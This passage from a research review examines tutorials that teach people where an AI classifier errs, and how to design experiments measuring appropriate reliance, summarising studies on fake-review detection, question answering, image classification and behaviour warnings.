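Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, used examples in tutorials that taught people to do the task better using patterns an AI had found. In the formula for team accuracy, this kind of tutorial is meant to raise the person's accuracy on the cases she keeps, while a tutorial on error regions is meant to change which cases those are.

The task was to tell genuine reviews from fake ones in a set of 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half were real reviews from TripAdvisor, and online workers who had only imagined a stay wrote the other half. People are bad at spotting such fakes, but a simple model based on word counts classified 86.3% of the test reviews correctly. One of its patterns was that fake reviews tend to contain the word "Chicago", because people who imagine a visit often name the city instead of specific places.

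Lai and colleagues tested five tutorials:

1. Guidelines from research papers, for example that fake reviews contain more superlatives and genuine ones more details about the room and location.
2. Ten random reviews. The learner judged each one, then saw the right answer, the model's answer and the ten most important words, in red if they suggested a fake and in green if they suggested a genuine review.
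3. Ten reviews chosen to include as many of the important words as possible.
4. Ten reviews chosen so that important words came up again after a gap, an approach known as spaced repetition.
5. The guidelines together with the reviews from the fourth tutorial.

In the first experiment, 480 online workers were split evenly between these tutorials and a group with no training. Each person then judged 20 new reviews without help from the model. Accuracy after the tutorials was about 60%. Every tutorial group was more accurate than the untrained group, but the difference was statistically significant only for the guidelines and the random examples.

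The researchers predicted that carefully chosen examples would work better than random ones, but they found no sign of this. The groups had 80 people each, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage. It also didn't directly test GREEDY-SELECT, which chooses examples to prevent errors, because the methods it tested chose examples to cover important words. The result is still a reason to be cautious about the simulations, in which better selection clearly helped.

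Learners' opinions were a poor measure of how well a tutorial worked. About 90% of people given both guidelines and examples found their tutorial useful, the highest share of any group, but their advantage over the untrained group wasn't statistically significant.

In a second experiment, another 480 people took the combined tutorial and then got different amounts of help while they judged the reviews. Those who saw the important words in red and green were right more than 70% of the time. Adding the model's answer and a statement that the model was about 86% accurate did not significantly improve their results further. People who saw both could have scored about 86% by accepting every answer, so they relied on the model too little even after the tutorial.

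Everyone in that experiment took the tutorial, so the results can't show how much the tutorial contributed. A third experiment, again with 480 people, compared training with no training when important words were highlighted in the reviews. Training helped with all three ways of choosing the words to highlight, and the overall effect was statistically significant. Participants' accuracy after training was still only about 70%. The simple model's highlights and examples were more useful than those from a larger model, even though the larger model was more accurate (90.9%).

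These experiments are good evidence that a short tutorial can make people somewhat better at a task. They provide little evidence about whether a tutorial helps people decide when to use an AI, because participants in the first and third experiments never saw the model's answers to the test reviews.

But the two aims can overlap. Lai and colleagues point out that in a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" may be part of a genuine comparison between cities. A learner who knows why the word is common in fake reviews of Chicago hotels could guess that the model will make mistakes on reviews like the New York one, and so find an error region by herself.

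### Writing rules or reading them

In the 2021 lessons, people write their own rules. Mozannar and colleagues expected this to make learners think about each example and remember it better, and they drew on education research about the importance of feedback and retention. The designer can also turn the rules into guidelines for later users.

However, people often write the wrong rule, as half of the learners in the 2021 study did. One correct rule was that the AI was bad at questions about movies. Another learner saw the same example and wrote "The AI isn't good at comparing media release dates", which fits that question but doesn't cover the rest of the region. Others wrote unusable rules, such as "AI omitted important terms".

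Lai and colleagues saw something similar when they asked 16 engineering students to think aloud during a tutorial. All 12 who saw examples were confused about why particular words suggested a fake or genuine review, and they made up their own reasons to help them remember. Seven simply matched words they had memorised. One said, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive".

When learners are given the rules, they all get the same information, and the designer can check it first. But the lessons then depend on how good the descriptions are. One region in the traffic-light tutorial was described as "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage". This fits nearly every image in the task, so a learner could have learned only from the example, the accuracy figures or the gallery. She might have written a better rule herself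 after looking at the gallery.

A designer could ask learners to write a rule first and then show them the supplied one, so that they think about the examples but don't leave with a wrong rule. None of these studies tried this. The results from 2021 and 2023 also can't show whether supplied rules are better, because the two studies differed in the task, the AI and most of the other steps as well.

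### The number of lessons

Real tutorials have had seven to ten lessons or examples. The 2021 tutorial had nine lessons. In 2023, the researchers found ten regions for the traffic lights, and for the exam questions they taught the seven regions with the highest gain out of 12. Lai and colleagues chose ten examples to keep sessions to 30 minutes or less.

These numbers come from practical limits, and none of the studies compared shorter tutorials with longer ones. GREEDY-SELECT can help a designer decide what to cut because it chooses the most valuable lesson first. In the 100% setting, each further lesson adds no more than the one before, so a designer with time for only five lessons can use the first five. In the simulation with photographs, going from four examples to 14 added 0.2 percentage points.

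Memory may limit the number further. In the think-aloud study, the eight students who had guidelines remembered and used a couple of them. The four who had only guidelines all felt there were too many to memorise. The group is very small, but if it is typical, people may forget most of a ten-rule tutorial before they start work.

An earlier study, which Mozannar and colleagues describe in the 2021 paper, used just seven examples that researchers picked by hand. The lessons made people better at detecting the failures of an AI that answered questions about images. Hand-picking is therefore a reasonable option for a designer who knows her AI well but doesn't have the data for a search.

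### Weaknesses, strengths or both

Stringham and colleagues teach only failures, which keeps the tutorial short and suits people who rely on the AI too much.

A tutorial like this could do harm if learners are already cautious. A learner who watches the AI fail in lesson after lesson may conclude that it is worse than it is and reject good answers outside the regions too. The human-AI card may help prevent this, because it gives the overall accuracy before the first lesson.

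The tutorials of Lai and colleagues had the opposite imbalance. The AI happened to get all ten examples right, since it did even better on its training data than on new reviews. Even after seeing it make no mistakes, learners relied on it too little. Lai and colleagues concluded that a tutorial should show both an AI's strengths and its weaknesses.

The 2023 lessons by Mozannar and colleagues include both, and the balance depends on how people already use the AI. A designer should therefore find out how much users rely on the AI before deciding what to emphasise.

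The choice of examples also gives the designer a lot of influence. In the 2021 paper, Mozannar and colleagues warn that someone could fake the AI's predictions in the lessons to make workers rely on it in high-stakes settings. A company that sells an AI could similarly mislead people with real predictions by showing mostly correct ones.

### Keeping the rules in view

In the 2021 study, learners' own rules stayed on the screen beside each test question. In the 2023 study, people who took only the lessons had to remember the rules, while others also saw the relevant rule next to the AI's answer. The students in the think-aloud study wanted their guidelines to stay available. One said that the tutorial was helpful but that it was hard not being able to refer back to it.

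Showing the list of rules on the screen is easy, and it means learners don't have to memorise them. They still have to notice which rule fits each case, and with ten rules they may stop checking the list.

Mozannar and colleagues found that even learners who had written correct rules, and could see them during the test, often let the AI answer questions that it got wrong. People in all of these studies took the test right after the lessons, so the results don't show how well they would remember the rules, or whether they would keep consulting the list, after a few weeks at work.

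## Designing a test of whether the tutorial worked

People may do better after a tutorial without having learned anything about where the AI makes mistakes, because the lessons also give them practice at the task, show them the AI at work and tell them how accurate it is overall. To separate these effects, a designer can randomly assign people to groups that each get a little more of the tutorial than the last.

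### Comparison groups

| Group | What people get before the test | Explanation the group helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Instructions for the task | People would have done as well with no help |
| Stated accuracy | One overall figure for the AI | People only needed to know how good the AI is overall |
| Subgroup table | The overall figure and the AI's accuracy on several kinds of case | A printed table works as well as lessons |
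| Practice | The same table, then the same examples as in the tutorial, with feedback but no regions | People only needed practice |
| Full tutorial | The table, the examples, the region descriptions and the advice | – |

All of the last four groups are needed to show what the regions add. If people with the subgroup table do as well as people who took the tutorial, the designer can hand out the table and skip the lessons. If the practice group does as well, its members either worked out the regions themselves, as some players did in the Marvin game, or simply got better at the task.

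The group with no information is the least useful, since its members may do badly only because they couldn't know how good the AI was. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can blame a loss on biased judgement only if people had the information a rational person would need to find the best decision. Of 39 studies that claimed to find biased decisions, only 10 gave people that information in at least one group.

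In their 2023 experiments, Mozannar and colleagues gave everyone the human-AI card, so they had no group without information and none with only the overall figure. The traffic-light study included a practice group, whose members answered examples and found out who was right but got no descriptions or advice. Their examples came from regions that Domino had found, while the full tutorial used regions from IntegrAI-Discover, so any difference in scores between the two groups could be due to the examples or the descriptions. The researchers left the practice group out of the exam study to save money.

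### How stated accuracy changes behaviour

The test needs a separate group that is told the AI's accuracy, because a single sentence about accuracy can change how people use an AI. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested this with 1,994 online workers. For each of 40 dates from real speed-dating events, workers predicted whether a participant wanted to see their date again, saw the model's prediction and could then change their answer.

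Some workers read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. The model's predictions were the same for everyone. After 20 dates, each worker saw a screen with her own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

Yin and colleagues measured how often a worker's final answer agreed with the model's. They also calculated a switch fraction:

switch fraction = times the worker changed to the model's answer ÷ times her first answer differed from the model's

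The table gives the effect of stated accuracy as eta squared, which is roughly the share of the differences between workers that stated accuracy accounts for:

| Measure | Before the feedback screen | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switch fraction | 6.1% | 1.4% |

Before the screen, workers who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than those who had read 60% or 70% or had seen no accuracy figure. After the screen, the effect of the stated accuracy was about a fifth as large, though still statistically significant. A bonus of 10 cents per right answer made no detectable difference.

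Even workers who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then saw it achieve only 80% agreed with it more often afterwards. Yin and colleagues suggest that people compared the model's accuracy with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 workers had been at least as accurate as the model in the first half.

In a second experiment, with 757 workers, the model got either 100% or 55% of its predictions right in the first half. Among workers who saw the perfect score, those who had read that the model was 90% accurate still followed it more often than those who had read 60%. Yin and colleagues found no significant difference among workers who saw the 55% score. A third experiment, with 1,042 workers, varied the model's accuracy in the first half but used the same predictions for everyone in the second. The accuracy that workers had seen affected how often they followed the model, whatever figure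 they had read at the start.

The examples in a tutorial's lessons also give people an impression of the AI's accuracy. The practice group therefore has to see the same examples, or the designer could mistake a general loss of trust for knowledge of the regions where the AI makes mistakes.

Yin and colleagues measured how often people followed the model, but not whether they followed it in the right cases. A high stated accuracy could make people accept more of an AI's answers, both good and bad.

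### Team accuracy and error prediction

Team accuracy is the most direct measure of whether a tutorial improves decisions, but it also depends on how good people are at the task. In the earlier example with 2,000 cases, the AI was right on 95% of type A and 35% of type B. Suppose people are also right on only 35% of type B when they decide alone, instead of 70%. At first they expect the AI to be right every time and always defer. After the tutorial, they recognise every type B case, expect the AI to get it wrong and decide it themselves:

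| Measure | Before the tutorial | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Error prediction | 1,600 of 2,000 (80%) | 1,750 of 2,000 (87.5%) |
| Team accuracy | 1,600 of 2,000 (80%) | 1,600 of 2,000 (80%) |

They have learned exactly what the tutorial taught, but they make as many mistakes as before.

Stringham and colleagues prefer error prediction for this reason. They add that a person who knows the AI is likely to be wrong may still defer to it because she is even less sure of her own answer.

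Better predictions of where the AI will fail help people only when they change decisions, for instance when someone passes type B cases to the colleague who is right on 90% of them. A test could include a button for asking a colleague or checking a reference book, with a small penalty for each use. People who had learned the regions could then use that knowledge to give better answers.

The wording of the question also matters. Stringham and colleagues asked people whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain, and treated the answers as predictions of its errors. But someone who can only guess, as in the earlier machine-learning example, may be right to use an AI that she expects to fail. A clearer test would ask "Will the AI get this right?" and "Would you use its answer?" separately.

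A person can also score well at predicting the AI's errors without knowing where it makes them. If the AI fails on 15 of 20 test questions, someone who always predicts failure scores 75%. The designer should therefore report people's accuracy separately for the questions the AI gets right and the questions it gets wrong.

### Counting overreliance and underreliance

A tutorial can reduce overreliance and increase underreliance by the same amount, leaving team accuracy unchanged. Counting the two separately would reveal this, but researchers don't agree on how. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found that definitions and measures were still fragmented.

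Many researchers use the looser definition mentioned earlier and count every accepted wrong answer as overreliance and every rejected right answer as underreliance. Someone who follows the best policy in the earlier table, deferring only on type A, still accepts 75 wrong answers on type A. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she also rejects about 50 right answers on type B. She would be counted as both overrelying and underrelying, although knowing the regions better wouldn't have helped her avoid either.

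Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose measuring the loss instead. They begin with the most that a person could gain by choosing between her own answer and the AI's on each case:

possible gain = best possible score − score of the AI or the person alone, whichever is higher

They then divide what she loses into two parts:

reliance loss = (best possible score − best score at her level of reliance) ÷ possible gain

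discrimination loss = (best score at her level of reliance − her actual score) ÷ possible gain

A participant's level of reliance is how often they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. Reliance loss comes from choosing the AI's answer too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from choosing it in the wrong cases.

The people who recognised 60% of type B and mistook 20% of type A for it scored 81.5%. The possible gain is 88.75 − 80 = 8.75 points. Assume that the questions have two possible answers and that people's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Their answers then differ from the AI's on 760 cases, of which 480 are type A. The best policy uses the AI on those 480, or 63%. These people use it on 496 cases, or 65%, so their overall reliance is almost perfect. The best score at that level is 88.25%:

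reliance loss = (88.75 − 88.25) ÷ 8.75 = 6%

discrimination loss = (88.25 − 81.5) ÷ 8.75 = 77%

These people already use the AI about as often as they should, so telling them its overall accuracy would help little. They need help recognising type B, so a tutorial on error regions should mainly reduce discrimination loss. A designer who reports only the share of answers people accept could miss this improvement.

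To calculate these losses, researchers need to know what each person would have answered alone. In most of the experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, participants answered before seeing the AI's answer. This gives clean data, but it makes everyone form an opinion first, which a busy user at work may not do.

In the traffic-light and exam tests, Mozannar and colleagues showed the AI's answer straight away and measured reliance by how often people pressed the "use AI" button. This count would miss people who read the AI's answer and then entered it themselves. Counting how often people's answers match the AI's would instead overstate reliance because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, people would sometimes have given the same answer anyway.

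### Time per case

A tutorial could also help people work faster without making them more accurate. Mozannar and colleagues recorded the time per case and left out any period of more than two minutes, presumably to exclude breaks. The test should also count the time spent on the lessons, since a ten-minute tutorial that saves two seconds per case saves no time overall until someone has worked through 300 cases. People may also work faster because they have stopped checking the AI's answers, so time is only useful alongside a measure of accuracy.

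### Measures for conversations with chatbots

Most of these measures assume that the AI gives one answer, which the person accepts or rejects. But a chatbot user may ask several follow-up questions, keep one paragraph of an answer and rewrite the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing the chatbot's text with the user's final version, tracking the user's choices throughout the conversation, and recording whether they check sources. They also propose planting errors in the chatbot's answers to see whether people rely on it less when it is wrong.

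*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) makes a related case for watching how people work, arguing that final outcomes can't separate "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance". Two people might accept the same correct answer, one after checking it and the other without reading it. They would get the same score, but only the first has a habit that will protect her when the chatbot is wrong.

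Requests for career or relationship advice may have no right answer to score. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend asking whether the person achieved her goal, possibly days or weeks later. That outcome is closer to what users care about, but many things besides the chatbot affect whether a career plan works out. A first test of a tutorial is easier to interpret if the tasks have answers the researchers can check.

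### How many people to test

The number of people needed depends on how much their scores vary. In the traffic-light study, 50 people without lessons judged 20 images each with the AI's help, and the standard error of their average accuracy was 1.4 percentage points. The spread between people, measured as a standard deviation, was therefore:

1.4 × √50 ≈ 9.9 points

For two groups of equal size, a common approximation is:

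people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × spread² ÷ difference²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

| Real difference in team accuracy | People per group | Total for four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 62 | 248 |
| 2 points | 385 | 1,540 |

With 50 people per group, a study has about a 71% chance of detecting a 5-point difference and about a 17% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. It can easily miss a modest benefit, so a non-significant result wouldn't show that the tutorial had no effect.

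The 2-point row may be more realistic for comparing the tutorial with practice, since practice alone could provide some of the benefit. The overall gain is also smaller if people improve only in an error region. Type B makes up a quarter of the cases, so an 8-point improvement on type B alone is a 2-point improvement overall.

Giving each person more cases greatly reduces the number of people needed. For someone who is right about 77% of the time, chance alone produces a spread of about 9.4 points over 20 cases, which is nearly all of the 9.9 points observed. With 40 cases each, the designer would need roughly 34 people per group to detect a 5-point difference and 212 to detect a 2-point one. These rough estimates assume that all cases are equally hard and that people don't get tired.

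Making several comparisons requires more people. If the designer compares the tutorial with three other groups and divides the 5% significance level by three, she needs 83 people per group instead of 62. She should also choose the main measure before collecting any data, as Yin and colleagues did, because one of several measures may improve by chance. She should also allow for the possibility that the tutorial makes things worse. Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported that an intervention had a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five reported a negative effect and six reported no clear effect.

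### How a test can mislead

Stringham and colleagues gave people the same 20 questions before and after the lessons, in random order, and had no untaught group. People may do better the second time because they have already thought about the questions or understand the instructions better. A designer can instead prepare two sets of questions and have half the people start with one set and half with the other, as Yin and colleagues did. The designer still needs an untaught group to measure the effect of practice.

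Researchers may add extra cases from error regions so that people have enough chances to use the rules, but this can make the tutorial look more useful than it is. Suppose type B makes up a quarter of cases at work but half of the test. People who recognise 60% of type B but mistake 28% of type A for it would score 7 points more on the test than if they always deferred, but they would gain nothing at work. The designer can keep the extra cases if she calculates accuracy on each type separately and weights the results by how common the types are at work. Stringham and colleagues also added questions that matched none of the taught patterns, which is a good way to check whether people apply the warnings too widely.

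Seven of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used simulated AIs. Simulation lets researchers choose exactly where the AI fails, so they can tell whether people learned the right rule. But if a simulated AI is always wrong inside a region and always right outside it, people never see the exceptions that could make them doubt a correct rule.

If people are tested straight after the lessons, a second test with new cases a week or a month later would show how much of the lessons they still remember and use.

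Participants may not follow the task. Stringham and colleagues first piloted their study with six online workers. Some gave nonsensical reasons for their choices, and others assumed they could use resources besides the AI. Even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six responses. They then recruited 20 people from their own network, mainly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. These participants could ask questions about the task, but they may have known more about chatbots than most users and may have wanted the study to succeed.

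Mozannar and colleagues used online workers with good records and excluded anyone who failed every attention check. Such checks catch careless people but not those who misunderstand the task. Exclusions and dropouts can also distort the comparison. If careless people drop out of a long tutorial but stay in a short control group, those left in the tutorial group will be more careful on average and could score higher even if the lessons taught them nothing. The designer should report how many people left each group and, where possible, include everyone originally assigned to each group in the analysis.

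## Experiments with image and text classifiers

The four experiments below tested whether people can learn where a classifier makes mistakes, or whether knowing this helps them decide. None had every comparison group described above, and two used a simulated AI. Only the traffic-light study had a real AI, full lessons, and a group that got no lessons but knew the AI's overall accuracy.

### Practice at predicting mistakes

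Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, tested whether practice helps people predict an AI's mistakes. The AI answered questions about photographs by choosing from 1,000 possible answers, and its mistakes followed some odd patterns. When asked about the colour of a small object, it might name the main colour of the whole picture. It might also say what people were doing in a picture that contained no people.

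Untrained people expected too much of this AI. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), an earlier version of the same research, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues asked 88 online workers to predict whether the AI would answer questions correctly. The workers predicted success 75% of the time, but the AI was right on only about 62% of the questions. They were often optimistic about counting, which AI systems of this kind did badly.

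For the main experiment, the researchers chose seven common questions, such as "Is it raining?" and "How many people are there?". Each worker had one question and 100 photographs, and predicted for each photograph whether the AI would answer correctly, without seeing its answer. One group found out after each of the first 50 predictions whether the AI had been right, and another group got no feedback. Both then made 50 more predictions without feedback. Other workers did the same with a harder task, predicting the AI's exact answer. The table gives their accuracy on the last 50 photographs:

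| Task | No feedback | Feedback on the first 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the AI will be right | 62.7% | 75.8% |
| Predict the AI's exact answer | 21.3% | 51.1% |

Someone who always predicted success would have been right 58.3% of the time. People without feedback did only slightly better, and feedback added 13 points. But these averages come from very few people. The 2017 paper, which reports the same figures, had two workers per question in each group, or 14 in all.

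In this study, Chandrasekaran and colleagues picked seven questions by hand but drew the photographs at random, and each learner practised on 50 photographs. The study is therefore not evidence that a few well-chosen examples are enough. Mozannar and colleagues mistakenly describe it in their 2021 paper as teaching with seven handpicked examples.

The first row of the table may also overstate what people learned about individual photographs. Suppose the AI is right on 85% of the rain questions and 30% of the counting questions (these numbers are invented). A worker with feedback could soon notice which result was more common for her question. If she always predicted success for rain, or failure for counting, she would be right 85% or 70% of the time without telling any two photographs apart. The 58.3% benchmark doesn't rule this out, because it uses the same guess for all seven questions.

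The second row is better evidence. Always guessing the AI's most common answer to each question would have been right 31.4% of the time, while people with feedback were right 51.1% of the time, so they must have learned something about how the AI's answers varied between photographs. For example, they learned that the AI usually answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" rather than a clock time, and which pictures went with which answer.

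The 2017 paper also tested a format that resembles the galleries in later tutorials. Fourteen people practised on sets of 4 to 16 photographs for which the AI had given the same answer, and guessed what that answer was. During practice they were right 68.7% of the time, compared with 49.3% for people who practised on single photographs. But when tested on single photographs, they were right 41.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the other group. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that looking for what a set had in common distracted people from the details of each picture. The result is tentative because each group had 14 people, but it is a reason to follow a gallery with practice on single new cases.

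Some workers saw how confident the AI was in its top five answers, and others saw a map of the parts of the picture that had most influenced it. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved their predictions in either task, with or without feedback, though the groups were small and the experiments could have missed a modest benefit. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

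A small neural network predicted the AI's failures slightly better than people did. It used the AI's scores for all 1,000 possible answers and was right 81% of the time, but it learned from about 81,000 examples, whereas people saw only 50. A designer with access to such scores could use them to warn users about individual cases.

All of these results concern how well people predict the AI's errors. Participants did not have to decide whether to use the AI's answer, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether better predictions lead to better decisions.

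### Lessons about a simulated AI

In their 2021 paper, Mozannar and colleagues tested how people decide whether to answer questions about Wikipedia passages themselves or let an AI answer. They first analysed the errors of one of the best AI systems for such questions but found only a few small error regions. So they built a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics, such as soccer, politics or music, and always wrong on the others. They also removed from each passage a sentence that helped support the answer, which made the questions harder and gave people a reason to use the AI.

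They randomly assigned 150 online workers to three groups of 50:

- The taught group took the nine lessons described earlier and wrote a rule after each one. In the test, they had to decide whether to use the AI without seeing its answer.
- The untaught group went straight to the test, where they could see the AI's answer before deciding.
- A third group took simpler lessons, without the contrasting cases or typical words. They solved nine examples and wrote rules, then read nine more examples. In the test, they also couldn't see the AI's answer.

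Everyone answered 15 questions, of which the AI got seven right and eight wrong. The researchers scored the answers with a measure called F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the right one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the words in the given answer that belong to the right answer, and recall is the share of the right answer's words that the given answer includes. If the right answer is "Barack Obama" and someone writes "President Barack Obama", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, or 80 on a scale of 100. The ± figures are 95% intervals:

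| Measure | Taught | Untaught, saw the AI's answers | Simpler lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall F1 | 58.2 ± 3.4 | 57.6 ± 3.4 | 52.9 ± 3.4 |
| F1 when they used the AI | 50.7 ± 4.7 | 57.8 ± 4.9 | 48.1 ± 5.3 |
| F1 when they answered themselves | 67.6 ± 4.7 | 57.6 ± 4.7 | 56.9 ± 4.6 |
| Share of questions given to the AI | 55.2% | 48.9% | 45.4% |

Overall, the taught group scored 0.6 points more than the untaught group, with an approximate 95% interval of −4.2 to 5.4. But the untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer, which they could reject if it seemed wrong. Mozannar and colleagues hid the answers from the taught group so that people could rely only on the lessons. The experiment had no untaught group without the answers, so it can't show how much the lessons added. It also had no group that was given an accuracy figure instead of lessons.

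The comparison with the simpler lessons is fairer, because neither group saw the AI's answers. The full lessons led by 5.3 points, with an interval of about 0.5 to 10.1. This suggests that the design of a lesson matters, although the simpler lessons may still have done harm and the full ones nothing. In their 2023 paper, Mozannar and colleagues describe the earlier study's result as a 5% improvement, which is close to the lead over the simpler lessons but much larger than the lead over the untaught group.

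The taught group did 10 points better than the untaught group when participants answered on their own and 7 points worse when they used the AI. Both differences were statistically significant. The researchers conclude that teaching helped people know when to answer for themselves, but not when to defer to the AI.

That conclusion is less certain than it looks, because each person chose which questions went into which row. Suppose an untaught person works out the answer to an easy question, sees that the AI gives the same answer, and presses the button because it is quicker than entering the answer. Her correct answer is then credited to the AI, and the questions she answers herself are harder on average. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this habit as the reason the untaught group did better when using the AI. It could also explain why they did worse on their own, even if no one learned anything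 about topics.

The taught group did hardly better than chance at choosing when to use the AI. Someone who used the AI on randomly chosen questions would score 46.7 on those questions on average, since it was right on seven of the 15. The taught group scored 50.7 ± 4.7. Someone who knew the topics and followed the rules perfectly would have scored 100.

### Learners who wrote correct rules

In the taught group, 25 of the 50 people wrote correct rules about the AI, such as "AI is bad at movies". Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow, or about the type of question instead of its topic, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. Only 14 of the 50 people who took the simpler lessons wrote correct rules. The researchers judged the rules without seeing anyone's test results.

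| Measure | Correct rules | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overall F1 | 62.8 ± 4.7 | 53.5 ± 4.9 |
| F1 when they used the AI | 53.4 ± 6.7 | 50.0 ± 6.8 |
| F1 when they answered themselves | 73.9 ± 6.2 | 60.6 ± 7.1 |
| Share of questions given to the AI | 53.3% | 58.9% |
| Minutes per question | 0.54 | 0.68 |

People who wrote correct rules scored 9.3 points higher overall, a statistically significant difference. This doesn't prove that the rules helped them, because nobody assigned people at random to write correct ones. Even if the rules were useless, a careful reader would be more likely both to notice what a set of passages has in common and to find the answer in a new passage.

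The table points in that direction. People with correct rules answered about 47% of the questions themselves and did 13.3 points better on them than the other learners, which accounts for roughly 6 of the 9 points. Knowing that the AI is bad at movies doesn't help anyone find a release date in a passage. (It might encourage her to read the passage more carefully, so the rules could still have had some effect.)

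With their own rules on the screen, people whose rules were correct used the AI on about 8 of the 15 questions, and only a little over 4 of those answers were right. If the rules had mainly improved people's choices, the AI answers they used should have been much more accurate.

Comparing these 25 people with the whole untaught group would also be misleading, because the untaught group presumably included careful readers too, and the experiment gives no way to identify them.

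### Topics with and without a lesson

The nine lessons covered nine of the 11 topics, so Mozannar and colleagues could compare topics that people had learned about with two that they hadn't:

| Overall F1 | Taught group | Untaught group |
|---|---|---|
| Nine topics with a lesson | 56.8 ± 3.6 | 56.0 ± 3.6 |
| Two topics without a lesson | 70.9 ± 10.5 | 72.9 ± 10.7 |

Both groups did better on the two topics without a lesson, probably because those questions were easier, so it is more useful to compare the groups with each other. The taught group scored 0.8 points higher than the other group on topics with a lesson and 2 points lower on topics without one. Lessons that worked would produce a pattern like this, but the differences are much smaller than the margins of error.

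The difference is a little clearer on questions where people used the AI. The taught group scored 51.4 on topics with a lesson and 43.0 on those without, while the untaught group scored about the same on both. However, the 43.0 has a margin of error of 17 points because few test questions came from the two topics without a lesson, so the lessons may or may not have helped.

### Warnings beside the case

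The experiments in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, by Cabrera and colleagues, compared three groups of people. The first worked without an AI. The second worked with an AI and read that it was 90% accurate. The third did the same, but also saw a warning beside each case of a type that the AI often got wrong.

The warnings appeared during the work rather than in a tutorial, so people didn't have to remember or recognise anything. The results therefore show whether the information helps when it arrives at exactly the right moment. A tutorial that taught the same facts would probably help less.

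The researchers recruited 225 online workers, 25 for each group in each of three tasks. One task was to spot fake hotel reviews. The others were to sort satellite images into ten types of landscape and to identify ten species of bird. Sixteen people failed an attention check or scored so low that the researchers left them out. Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was simulated, and its accuracy depended on the type of case:

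| Cases | Number | AI's accuracy | Satellite examples | Bird examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 20 | 95% | All types | All species |
| First failure group | 5 | 40% | Clouds and glaciers | Two species of wren |
| Second failure group | 5 | 20% | Meadows and golf courses | Two species of woodpecker |

The failure groups for reviews were very short reviews and those with many exclamation marks. In the tasks with ten possible answers, a warning could include how often the AI confused two of them.

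The next table shows how people who had the AI and the warnings compared with the other two groups. The ranges are 95% intervals for the difference in accuracy over all 30 cases:

| Task | Compared with no AI | Compared with the AI and no warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 6 to 22 points better | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | No significant difference | No significant difference |
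| Birds | 0 to 16 points better | No significant difference |

Cabrera and colleagues conclude that descriptions of an AI's behaviour can significantly improve accuracy. But the significant results come from the middle column, which combines the effect of the warnings with the effect of having an AI at all. Only the last column separates the effect of the warnings from that of the stated accuracy, and its overall results give no clear evidence of a benefit.

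The results don't show that the warnings were useless either. Each group had about 23 people left, and the intervals in the middle column extend about 8 points in either direction. An experiment this size could easily miss an improvement of 5 points.

### Corrected failures and greater reliance elsewhere

Warnings could raise accuracy by helping people correct the AI's answers in the failure groups, or by making them more willing to accept its answers on the other 20 cases.

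Only in the woodpecker task was there clear evidence that warnings helped people correct the AI's mistakes. People who used the AI without warnings did worse at identifying woodpeckers than people with no AI, apparently because they trusted its wrong answers. People who saw the warnings did better than those who used the AI without them. The warnings may have worked here because they were easy to act on. If the AI labels a bird a red-headed woodpecker, a person warned that it often confuses that species with the red-bellied one has an obvious alternative to check.

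In the other five failure groups, accuracy didn't differ significantly between people who saw warnings and those who didn't. For the satellite images, the researchers suggest that people hardly needed help. Participants were right about 90% of the time on their own and could spot most of the AI's mistakes without a warning.

Cabrera and colleagues think the more consistent effect is that people rely more on the AI in ordinary cases. They suggest that once people see that the AI's errors fall in particular groups of cases, it seems more dependable elsewhere. If so, a tutorial about an AI's failures might also reduce underreliance, rather than make people suspicious of everything.

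The evidence for this effect is weak. On ordinary hotel reviews, people with the AI alone were about 13.5 points more accurate than people with no AI, and people who also had warnings were about 20.5 points more accurate. The 7-point difference between the two AI groups wasn't statistically significant. On the satellite images, the gains were about 4.5 and 5.5 points. On the birds, both AI groups were more accurate than the group with no AI, but didn't differ significantly from each other.

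People may also need time to benefit from warnings. In the review task, both AI groups began at a similar level, and the group with warnings improved by about 0.6 points per case, or 18 points from the first review to the last. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the result is best treated as a hypothesis for another experiment.

### The effect of extra failures

Ten of the 30 cases came from the failure groups, far more than an AI with 90% accuracy would allow. The simulated AI was right on 95% of ordinary cases and 30% of failure cases, so an overall accuracy of 90% requires:

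95 − (65 × share of failure cases) = 90

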